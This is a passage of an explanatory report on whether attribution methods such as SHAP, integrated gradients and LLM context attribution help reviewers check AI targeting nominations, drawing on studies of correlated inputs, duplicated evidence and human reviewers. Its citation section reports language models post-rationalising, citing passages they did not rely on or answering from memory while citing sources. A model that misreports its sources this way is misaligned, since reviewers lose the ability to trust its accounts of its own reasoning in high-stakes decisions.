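To find out whether ordinary training avoids the problem, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, changing only the random seed. Five datasets were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three contained small images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time up and down by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether the attributions could predict two things: whether raising the input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

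SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case, did much better than chance on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough that the slope at one point described them well.

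The result for the direction of change is weaker evidence than it seems. The test takes a large positive attribution to mean that raising the input raises the score. This interpretation fails even for a weighted sum, because a below-average value on a positively weighted input gets a negative attribution. Under the averaging rule, someone with −1 on intercepts has an attribution of −0.33, yet a higher intercept value would raise his score. If cases lie evenly on both sides of the baseline, SHAP would do no better than chance on such a model. Integrated gradients did better when the baseline was the minimum of every input, as expected, since no case can then fall below the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the interpretation on the ground that other researchers use attributions this way.

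The gradient did better in the tests, but it doesn't solve the reviewer's problem either. The tests used small changes, which a slope is suited to predict, while a misattributed phone call may change an input a great deal. For the score that levels off once the intercept value reaches 1, the man's gradient is 0, but withdrawing his intercepts would remove his whole score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly with the changed input.

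### An input that only corrects another

An attribution bar can also be correct about the score but mislead the reviewer about the evidence. Suppose a classifier reads an intercept input I and the phone call volume V in the region where the person lives. The intercept input rises with call volume because the service collects more from a busy network, so I equals a hostile signal plus V. The classifier's score is I − V, which recovers the signal exactly, even though V by itself is unrelated to hostility.

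For a person with a signal of 1 in a region with a volume of 1, I is 2, V is 1 and the score is 1. With average values of 0 as the baseline, interventional SHAP and integrated gradients both give +2 to intercepts and −1 to call volume. A reviewer would naturally read the −1 as a point in the person's favour, although it reflects only where he lives. Comparing three people with the same signal shows how much the attributions can vary. The conditional values assume that signal and volume are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, which gives I and V a correlation of 0.71.

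| Call volume | Intercept input | Score | Interventional SHAP (I, V) | Conditional SHAP (I, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0, +1 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | +2, −1 | +1, 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | +3, −2 | +1.25, −0.25 |

Statisticians call an input like V a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that suppressors make the weights of linear models misleading. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for how popular explanation methods treat suppressors. Simple gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP all attribute importance to the suppressor.

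The suppressor's credit grows with the noise correlation. In their two-input problem, the suppressor gets no weight if the noise in the two inputs is uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.8, with the variances they use in their plots, its weight is slightly larger than that of the input carrying all the information. Other settings give it more than twice that input's weight, so a reviewer could not avoid the problem by ignoring small attributions.

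Wilming and colleagues treat these bars as errors because they count an input as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier study by the same group, distinguishes this relation from influence on the model's decision, and argues that people often assume a method measures the relation when it measures the influence. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses the term "suppressor attributors" for methods that assign importance to inputs with no statistical relation to the outcome.

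The −1 correctly answers the reviewer's what-if question. If someone entered the call volume wrongly and the true figure were 0, the person's score would be 2 and the army would nominate him. The reviewer would be wrong, though, to treat the −1 as evidence of innocence. Someone who knew that V corrects I would add the two bars and get 1, the signal, but a chart with dozens of inputs is unlikely to mark which ones belong together.

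The methods that gave the suppressor no credit all use the correlations in the training data. One of them, from Haufe and colleagues, measures how strongly each input varies with the model's output. In the example, it gives 1 for intercepts and 0 for call volume. These figures describe the whole population and do not divide any one person's score among the inputs.

### Credit for inputs that could not change the outcome

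*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) criticizes Shapley values more broadly, on logical grounds. Huang and Marques-Silva look for the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the classifier's answer, whatever the other inputs are. An input that belongs to none of these sets is irrelevant to that answer. They searched small classifiers with yes/no inputs and found cases in which irrelevant inputs had non-zero Shapley values and relevant inputs had values of zero.

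One of their examples can be adapted to targeting. Suppose each source either raises a flag or doesn't. If the contact flag is up, the classifier nominates anyone with an intercept flag. If the contact flag is down, it requires both an intercept flag and a movement flag. A man with only a contact flag is not nominated, because both rules require an intercept flag, so his movement and contact flags are irrelevant. If every combination of flags is equally likely, his Shapley values are −0.417 for intercepts, −0.042 for movement and +0.083 for contacts. A reviewer might conclude that his contacts had brought him closer to nomination, although changing that flag alone would not affect the decision.

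In the worst of their cases, which has four inputs, the irrelevant input has the largest attribution, 0.17 against −0.12 for each of the other three. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that classifiers with such faults exist for any number of inputs above three, but not that the faults are common. For the mildest fault, a non-zero value for an irrelevant input, the proven minimum number of faulty classifiers is roughly the square root of the number of possible classifiers. That is a tiny share, although the researchers describe their bounds as fairly loose. The paper discloses that NeurIPS rejected it in 2023 and recommends that readers consult the public reviews.

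SHAP and the logical definition measure different things, and the logical definition is closer to what a reviewer wants to know. SHAP's arithmetic is still defensible, because the +0.083 is an average over orders, and in the orders where contacts come before intercepts, a contact flag does raise the chance of a nomination. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure that always gives irrelevant inputs zero, but concede that it will be hard to compute for complex models.

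### Testing faithfulness by removing inputs

Researchers testing whether an attribution is faithful to a trained model usually have no true answer to compare it with. They most commonly remove the inputs that the attribution ranks highest and see how much worse the predictions get. If the predictions barely change, the attribution presumably missed what the model relied on.

Wilming and colleagues show that this test shares the weakness of the methods it is used to evaluate. In the call-volume example, the score I − V predicts the signal with no error. Setting V to 0 raises the average squared error to 1, and setting I to 0 raises it to 2. V therefore counts as important under the test, and a chart that credits V passes. Shuffling an input's values among people, another common test, has the same fault.

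Setting an input to 0 also produces the unrealistic records described earlier. Hooker and colleagues' Remove and Retrain test avoids them by deleting the top-ranked inputs from the data and training a new model on the rest. When sources are correlated, the new model can recover much of the deleted information. Suppose past ratings in the fictional district followed the intercept value exactly, so training produced the intercepts-only rule. A classifier retrained without intercepts could still explain 85% of the variation in the ratings from movement and contacts. It would give the man 1.89 and keep him on the list, whereas the deployed classifier returns 0 if his intercept value falls to 0.

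"Without the source" can therefore mean two things. Retraining the classifier without intercepts shows what the service might have concluded if it had never collected them. The reviewer wants to know what the existing classifier, which already relies on intercepts, would return for this man without them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that retraining is often impossible because people who use explanations may have no access to the underlying model.

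### When explanation methods disagree

Without a reliable test, many practitioners compare several methods and look for agreement. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the sizes of the attributions could not be compared across methods.

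The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and simple gradients, on four datasets. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each, and a neural network learned to predict whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, had rated each defendant likely to reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, their rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.

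Explanation methods tended to disagree more when the model had more inputs, and at least as much for neural networks as for simpler models. This is discouraging for a classifier that draws dozens of inputs from each source. LIME and Kernel SHAP were an exception when both ranked patches of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

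When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know. Kernel SHAP was the most popular choice, picked in 67% of the conflicts that included it, but this reflects its reputation more than its accuracy.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the four divisions of the score I² × M showed, and agreement between them also proves little. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, published in 2023, gives developers a way to control how much explanations disagree while they train a model. A developer who used it could deliver charts that match because of the training, so the match would not be independent confirmation. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose,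 with almost no change to the predictions.

### Benchmarks that vary the correlation

Standard benchmarks have not settled which attribution method is most faithful. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions. For fused targeting scores, experiments that change only the correlation between sources are more useful, though they measure different things.

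Aas and colleagues measured distance from the conditional values, and Wilming and colleagues measured credit given to an input unrelated to the outcome. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the companion paper by Caraker and colleagues, measured whether the ranking of inputs stayed the same after retraining the model. It used 20 simulated inputs in four groups of five, with correlations from 0.1 to 0.95 and 50 random seeds at each correlation level.

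None of the three experiments removed a source from a fixed classifier and compared the new score with the one the chart implied. A method could pass the retraining test perfectly and still give the man three equal bars under both the highest-value rule and the lowest-value rule. Without his intercepts, he would stay on the list under the highest-value rule, but his score would fall to 0 under the lowest-value rule.

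## Does the problem change when a language model drafts the nomination?

In 2026, press accounts began to describe US targeting software that uses a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, to analyze the collected intelligence. Sources familiar with US operations told CNN that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted satellite, signals and other data during the Iran war and flagged potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). War on the Rocks reports that targeting systems "increasingly apply generative models" to the fused intelligence.

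A language model can read whole documents, such as a call transcript, a summary of a phone's movements or an informant's statement. The reviewer then needs to know which report led to the nomination, rather than which number raised the score. Lyngaas notes that the commander or an adviser has to know where the intelligence comes from, whether or not AI curated it, but his article mentions no display that would show them the source.

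### Removing reports from the file

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so an engineer can calculate how probable a whole sentence is, given the file that the model has read. The simplest attribution method, leave one out, deletes one report and measures how much less probable the drafted sentence becomes:

score of report i = log p(sentence | whole file) − log p(sentence | file without report i)

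Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this kind of credit contributive, because it concerns what caused the model to write a statement. Corroborative credit goes to any text that supports the statement. A text can have one kind of credit without the other. For example, a model that misreads a transcript may nominate someone because of it, even though the transcript gives no grounds for the nomination.

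Leave-one-out needs a separate model run for every report. ContextCite instead deletes random subsets of the text, keeping each piece with probability one half, and records how probable the original response remains. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of that response from which pieces were present, and uses the weights as the attributions. LIME and Kernel SHAP apply the same idea to a model's inputs. The fit uses Lasso, which pushes most weights to zero, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a generated statement usually depends on only a few passages. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

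A third approach computes Shapley values with the documents as players. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to divide a summary's value among its source documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) does the same for a model's answer, which is feasible only for a small number of documents. It acknowledges that one step assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because documents gathered for a single query tend to overlap.

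Much of the later work reduces the computation these calculations require or extends them. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each subset based on earlier results and need up to 30% fewer runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs can approximate every leave-one-out value at once, and *Tokengeist* (2026) traces credit back through multi-turn conversations.

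Hiding an input from a numerical classifier requires choosing a value to put in its place. A language model doesn't need a replacement, because a file with one report removed is still an ordinary file, although other reports may refer to the missing one.

Generated text also adds a difficulty because these methods explain its exact wording. Suppose the draft mentions a call "on 4 March" and only one report gives the date. Deleting that report makes the sentence very improbable, even if the model would still nominate the man using different words. To explain the decision, an engineer should measure the probability of the answer "nominate" and ignore the surrounding prose.

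### Two reports of one call

Suppose the army gives the fictional man's file to a language model that answers "nominate" or "do not nominate". Report A is a signals unit's summary of an intercepted call that places him at a weapons depot. Report B is a district briefing that repeats the content of the call without naming its origin. The probability of "nominate" is 2% with neither report in the file and 90% with either one or both.

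Leave-one-out attribution gives each report 0, because deleting either one alone changes nothing. The Shapley value gives each 44 percentage points, because whichever report comes first adds 88 points and the other adds nothing. The table compares this file with one in which the model nominates only if it has read both reports.

| Case | Neither report | One report | Both reports | Leave one out, each | Shapley, each |
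|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either report is enough | 2% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 44 |
| The model needs both | 2% | 2% | 90% | 88 | 44 |

Shapley values are the same in both cases, just as they were for the highest-value and lowest-value rules. ContextCite doesn't separate the cases either, since it gives each report half of the total rise in log-odds in both, leaving aside the Lasso penalty. A reviewer who saw leave-one-out and Shapley values side by side could separate the cases, because leave-one-out values of zero beside large Shapley values are a sign of redundancy.

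That still would not reveal that there was only one call. Every number in the first row would be the same if A and B described two different calls, collected separately, and either one alone was enough for the model. But two separate calls would be stronger evidence. In the earlier Bayes example, a second, independent reading would raise the probability that the man is a fighter from 0.7% to about 5%, while a second report of the first reading would leave it at 0.7%.

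More copies make ContextCite's answer worse. If five reports repeat the call, Shapley gives each a fifth of the credit. ContextCite gives each about a sixteenth of the rise in log-odds, and all five together less than a third. A random deletion shows how the model behaves without the call only if it removes all five reports, which happens once in 32 runs on average. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that this never happens, in which case the call gets no credit.

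Some methods would also draw the wrong conclusion from the zeros. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends leave-one-out with a rule that sorts passages into those that supplied the answer and those whose content the model mainly knew from training. If no passage has a positive score, the rule puts them all in the second group. For the man's file, the rule would attribute the nomination to what the model learned in training, although the probability of "nominate" is 2% without the call.

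*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite mistake, the false impression that "many sources agreed". In its example, one person gives directions to a café and a second repeats them, and the paper argues that the first should get the credit and the second almost none. But its score counts only the information that a passage adds to the rest of the context, so two exact duplicates each get zero, as the paper proves. The experiments are small, and in one test on GPT-2, a model from 2019, the score performed the same as deleting one passage at a time.

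*MaxShapley* (2025) aims instead to divide credit fairly among the websites a search engine draws on. It breaks an answer into key points and values each point by its best supporting source, so a second copy of that source adds nothing to the total. Two equally good copies would still split the credit equally. That may be a fair way to pay two publishers, but it does not show a reviewer whether one copied the other.

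### What happens when the evidence is duplicated

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested the duplicate problem directly on long documents such as financial reports, where a chart value may reappear in the text or the summary. They gave four models six pages containing a fact and at least one copy of it, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. When they covered the passage that the benchmark lists as the source, 76 to 94% of these answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had identified, 20 to 53% did. For about half of the answers (41 to 56%), then, covering only the listed passage suggested that the answer did not depend on it, but covering every copy showed that the answer depended on the fact.

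A reviewer might run the same check on a nomination by deleting report A and seeing whether the model still nominates the man. In the file above, the nomination would survive, but that would show only that the call was recorded twice, not that the case is robust.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. A passage with a copy elsewhere received about a third of the credit of an unduplicated one, and its average rank fell from about 3rd to 13th. All the copies together received about as much credit as a single unduplicated passage. A reviewer who read only the top of such a ranking could miss the call.

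The masking results rest on only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, from questions that the researchers selected because copies existed. But the effect was large in all four models, including OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6.1 Sol, where 94% of the answers survived the first mask and 53% survived the second.

The obvious remedy is to delete every copy together, but the copies are hard to find. Yuan and colleagues' automatic detector found 55% of the pages with copies, and 68% of the pages it flagged contained one. The problem is harder with intelligence reports, because two reports that place the man at the depot may be copies of one observation or two observations that agree, and their text can be identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires a record of who collected what and when, which district briefings often leave out.

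Even a perfect list of copies would not identify the one the model used because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, masking cannot show which of two passages the model read if both state the same fact. An engineer could change a detail in report A, such as the name of the depot, and see which version the draft repeats. That would show which report the draft follows when the two conflict, but not which one the model relied on when they agreed.

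### Citations that the model writes itself

A language model can also cite its sources by adding a marker to each sentence that points to a report. The same model generates these citations, so the reviewer needs evidence that they are accurate before relying on them. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also caused the model to make it. For example, a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write the sentence from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalisation and report it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

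Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model and added a control that the original lacked. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one. The researchers then pasted four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9 to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on a set based on web pages. No citations moved to that passage without the pasted words.

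The pasted words made the cartoon summary look like support, so a moved citation does not prove that the first one was false. A citation that stayed in place does not prove that the model used the passage, either. The test does show that matching words can be enough to get a passage cited, which matters when several reports in a file use the same phrases.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the test on three more models that developers had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. Two did about as well as the base model and one did slightly worse. If this holds for larger models, an army cannot assume that training a system to make accurate nominations will also make its citations accurate.

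In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the false date had used the passages, while one that gave the original date had relied on memory. Across six models, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%. The share also depended on the size of the change, rising for one model from 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off to 17.6% when it was more than a century off. Among the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation, about the same rate as for the other answers.

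Developers often check citations with a second program that judges whether the cited passage supports the sentence. In this experiment, these programs did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explains the failure in ordinary use, but in their test the cited passage gave a different date from the answer, so the checkers also missed a plain contradiction.

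These studies do not show that models usually ignore what they are given. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models relied on the supplied text 87.1% of the time when either the text or memory alone was enough to answer a question. Memory should matter even less for a man whom no public document mentions. It could still supply a general belief, such as that people who often change SIM cards are fighters, and that belief would not be attributed to any report in the file.

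Software often shortens documents before a language model reads them. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how citations can then point to the machine-written summary, with no link to the original passage. If the software summarised reports A and B separately, the draft could cite two summaries, and the reviewer could not trace either back to the one recording.

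Researchers disagree about whether outside tests can show that a model relied on a passage. Abbas and colleagues define reliance by what a model does when the passages change. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory, so researchers have to look inside the model. Its method is to alter the activity of individual components and see which ones affect the citation. That might eventually distinguish between two copies of a report, which masking cannot do, but it requires access to the model's internals.

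### Reasons in prose

A draft nomination would probably also contain an argument. Wallat and colleagues treat citations and written reasoning as different kinds of self-explanation. Earlier research they summarise found that models rely heavily on their written steps in some tasks, but in others produce them to justify an answer already reached. The citation experiments did not test written reasoning, so their error rates do not apply to it.

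The model's stated reasoning can mislead a reviewer even when the model did follow it. "Two reports place him at the depot" would accurately describe the file and why the model nominated him, but the reviewer would still have to discover that both reports describe the same call.

### When the army changes the model

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. He said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

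Switching to a language model from another vendor gives the reviewer the same problem as retraining the classifier, which can produce the same score for a different reason, but the change is larger. The two language models have different training data and may weigh the same reports differently. Abbas and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory in 15.7% of cases, compared with 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of nearly the same size from another company. The man's file could produce the same nomination before and after the switch, with report A cited in one draft and report B in the other.

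Unlike a fixed classifier, a language model may return different scores for the same file, because many systems choose words partly at random. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the same pages twice without controlling that randomness, its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse on 3% of the questions whose answer appeared in only one place.

None of these experiments used a targeting system or intelligence reports, and no public study that did has been found. The nearest evidence on duplication is that copies were most common in documents that summarise and restate other material, such as financial reports, where 54% of the questions had a copy, compared with 4% for tutorial slides. A file of briefings that draw on one another is probably closer to the financial reports.

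## What do people do when they are shown an attribution?

An attribution chart helps a reviewer only if he reads it correctly and makes better decisions because of it. Researchers have tested both with students, online workers, data scientists and fraud analysts. None of the experiments described here used intelligence reports, but in several, as in targeting review, a person accepts or rejects a case that a classifier has scored.

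### How well people read the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for explaining the model. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a chart of the curves shows the model itself.

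The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they replaced some people's ages with the average age, 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant did not know why age 38 had the strongest effect but concluded that it made sense because "the explanation clearly shows it". Another trusted SHAP because it was a publicly available tool.

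Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, they rearranged the names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were, and they rated the model as ready for use as the others did. About two thirds of all respondents rated its readiness above the midpoint. SHAP users also read their charts less accurately than users of the additive model.

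People with less training also overestimate what they have learned. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked 107 online participants to act as private lenders. After seeing loan requests with a model's predicted risk of default, they rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 on average. This rose to 4.75 when the software shaded each entry by its SHAP value. They then tried to predict the model's output for other applicants and got 2.66 of 8 questions right, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Their average rating was still 4.63 after the test, and fell to 3.64 only when they saw the answers. A second group of 40 people, supervised by a researcher over video call, lost confidence sooner. Their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to write down how the model worked, before any test. It was 4.10 after the test and 3.73 after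 they saw the answers.

This test put SHAP at a disadvantage, because a SHAP value explains one case and the questions were about others. It still points to a risk for a reviewer who sees hundreds of charts and gradually forms a picture of how the classifier works, with no correct answers to check it against.

Numbers can increase trust even when people don't know what they mean. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) describes an experiment in which people imagined depending on a food depot on another planet. Participants with a background in AI overestimated the diagnostic value of a robot's numbers, and those without it took the numbers as a sign of intelligence.

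### Checking alerts with and without SHAP

Misreading a chart would matter less if people still made better decisions with it. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP explanations improve people's decisions about alerts, which are cases that a classifier has flagged and a person has to confirm or dismiss.

In one experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten people whom a classifier had flagged as high earners. They saw each case twice, first with the person's details and the classifier's confidence score, then with a SHAP chart added. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test ruled out an effect larger than five percentage points in either direction. The chart also did not reduce the mental effort participants reported.

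The second experiment used 57 participants, mostly graduate students, and a classifier with 13 inputs that predicted school results. For each case, one group saw a SHAP chart and the other did not. The researchers again found no significant difference, but this result is much less precise and is compatible with SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

The charts did change the reasons that people gave. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without a chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 whose chart showed a large SHAP value for it. The researchers found this kind of effect in five of the fourteen cases, and found no case in which the chart made people overlook an input that others had considered without it.

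### Three experiments with fraud analysts

Fraud review comes closer to targeting because professionals do it under time pressure. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three fraud analysts decided whether to accept or decline online payments. They first saw only the transaction record, then the record with the classifier's score, and finally both, with an explanation listing the six inputs with the largest attributions. Half the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been 50% accurate.

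In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions for each condition. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing inputs at random and one listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in a timestamp.

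Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is this rare. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. The researchers therefore measured lost revenue, the share of the revenue from perfect decisions that the merchant lost through the analysts' mistakes.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Time per case | Lost revenue, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Time per case |
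|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Record and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Record, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Record, score and random list | not tested | not tested | 9.0% | 56.3 s |

In the first study, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to roughly chance. SHAP seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. In the second study, SHAP did not significantly change lost revenue or any measure of accuracy compared with the score alone, and it made the analysts slower. Part of the slowdown may have occurred because SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, and they may have learned to ignore the later ones.

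The analysts felt better informed with explanations. They said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME, although the increase with SHAP was not statistically reliable. They also recognised the placebos as poor information and rated them much lower, but their decisions were about as good with the random list as with SHAP.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a larger test that is directly relevant to the dispute over how to fill in hidden inputs. Their 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on five datasets covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. The researchers compared eight versions of SHAP, including the interventional and conditional ones, with a control that showed no explanation. The screen layout stayed the same,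 and participants did not know which version they were seeing.

No version improved participants' performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. The researchers treat this as a warning of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Standard technical measures of a chart's quality, including faithfulness, did not predict how clear people found it. So a developer could choose correctly between interventional and conditional SHAP and still see no improvement in reviewers' decisions.

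Researchers at the company Feedzai took part in all three of these studies, and the first two relied on the same three people, so the studies are not independent confirmations. The experiments by Weerts and colleagues provide separate evidence, and the students in them did not make better decisions with SHAP either.

### Where the comparison with targeting fails

Fraud analysts see only the cases that are hard for the classifier. The merchant in these studies automatically approved 82% of payments, automatically rejected 3%, and sent most of the rest to analysts. A targeting reviewer sees the people with the highest scores, where the classifier would appear more certain, so he might defer to it more than a fraud analyst does.

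Fraud was also far more common among the cases under review, at 15%, than fighters are in the fictional district, at one adult in a thousand. A merchant usually learns about a missed fraud when the card's owner disputes the charge. An army may never find out whether a person it killed was a fighter, so its reviewers have less chance to learn which charts misled them.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in the harm they do. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted an undetected fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price and a wrongly blocked purchase as a loss of 0.8 times the price. Targeting errors can't be compared in this way, because a wrongly accepted nomination may kill a civilian. Analysts rejected 17.0% of payments with the score alone, 13.7% with SHAP and 13.3% with the random list. The merchant gained nothing from this drop in rejections, but in a targeting cell the same drop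 in positive decisions would mean fewer approved strikes. The content of the explanations probably did not cause the drop, since the random list had about the same effect.

Fraud analysts could also examine the evidence themselves. Their screen showed the addresses, the purchase, the device and the card's history, and a senior colleague could contact the customer about a doubtful payment. In the study by Jesus and colleagues, the analysts were most accurate with this evidence alone. The officers who described Lavender said that nobody had to look at the raw intelligence, and a reviewer in that position would depend much more on the score and any chart beside it.

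### More agreement, including with wrong advice

Experiments in other fields have had similar results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of many experiments, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the prediction did not improve it further. It also cites work in which explanations made people follow advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations.

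Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose a classifier nominates 80 fighters and 20 civilians. A reviewer who accepts 70% of each group accepts 56 fighters and rejects 6 civilians, so he makes 62 correct decisions. If a chart makes him more trusting and he accepts 90% of each group, he makes 74 correct decisions, but he also accepts 18 civilians instead of 14.

A different reviewer might use the chart to look harder at doubtful cases, and accept 60 fighters and reject 14 civilians. He also makes 74 correct decisions, but he accepts only 6 civilians. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* notes more generally that the same gain in accuracy can come from following correct advice more often or from getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Anyone who tests attribution charts for targeting should therefore report both how often the reviewers were right and how many wrong nominations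 they accepted.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that most controlled studies record whether people accept a suggestion after seeing it, and so reveal little about how they weigh the information. For example, a record that a fraud analyst approved a payment doesn't show whether the analyst relied on the attribution chart, decided against it, or didn't read it.

Explanations in prose may share the problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) studies explanations that language models write from SHAP attributions, and its subtitle calls them "trust heuristics rather than decision aids". It also cites work in which placebo explanations satisfied users as much as ones they could act on. A paragraph that turned the man's three bars into three reasons would probably be easier to read than the chart, but it would contain no more evidence.

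### What the bars hide when the sources overlap

None of the SHAP experiments above compared charts of strongly correlated inputs with charts of independent ones, so the risk that overlapping sources mislead a reviewer is an inference from the mathematics and from how people read charts in general.

The closest evidence comes from one problem in the exercise by Kaur and colleagues, where the dataset recorded each person's education twice, as a category and as a number. Credit can spread over two such inputs, so that each looks less important than education really is. Although the researchers asked about both inputs, only 3 of the 11 data scientists noticed that anything was wrong. Eleven people are too few for a reliable rate, the count combines users of both tools, and there was no comparison group without the duplicate. But these participants had the data in front of them and worked with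 such models for a living, so a reviewer who sees only a chart would be less likely to notice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* studies a related situation, in which one AI system gives separate advice for each type of data it reads. Agreement between the types is "non-diagnostic" by design, meaning it does not indicate whether the advice is correct. Reviewers using a fused targeting system with overlapping sources are in nearly the same position.

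A chart could mislead such a reviewer in at least three ways.

Under the averaging rule, the man's chart has three bars of 0.67. The chart accurately describes the classifier, but a reviewer who reads it as a description of the evidence could take the bars for three separate confirmations. The reviewer would then be reasoning as if the sources were independent, which in the earlier Bayes example raises the probability from 0.85% to 29%.

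Conditional SHAP can create the same impression even when the classifier reads only one source, as its three bars for the intercepts-only rule showed.

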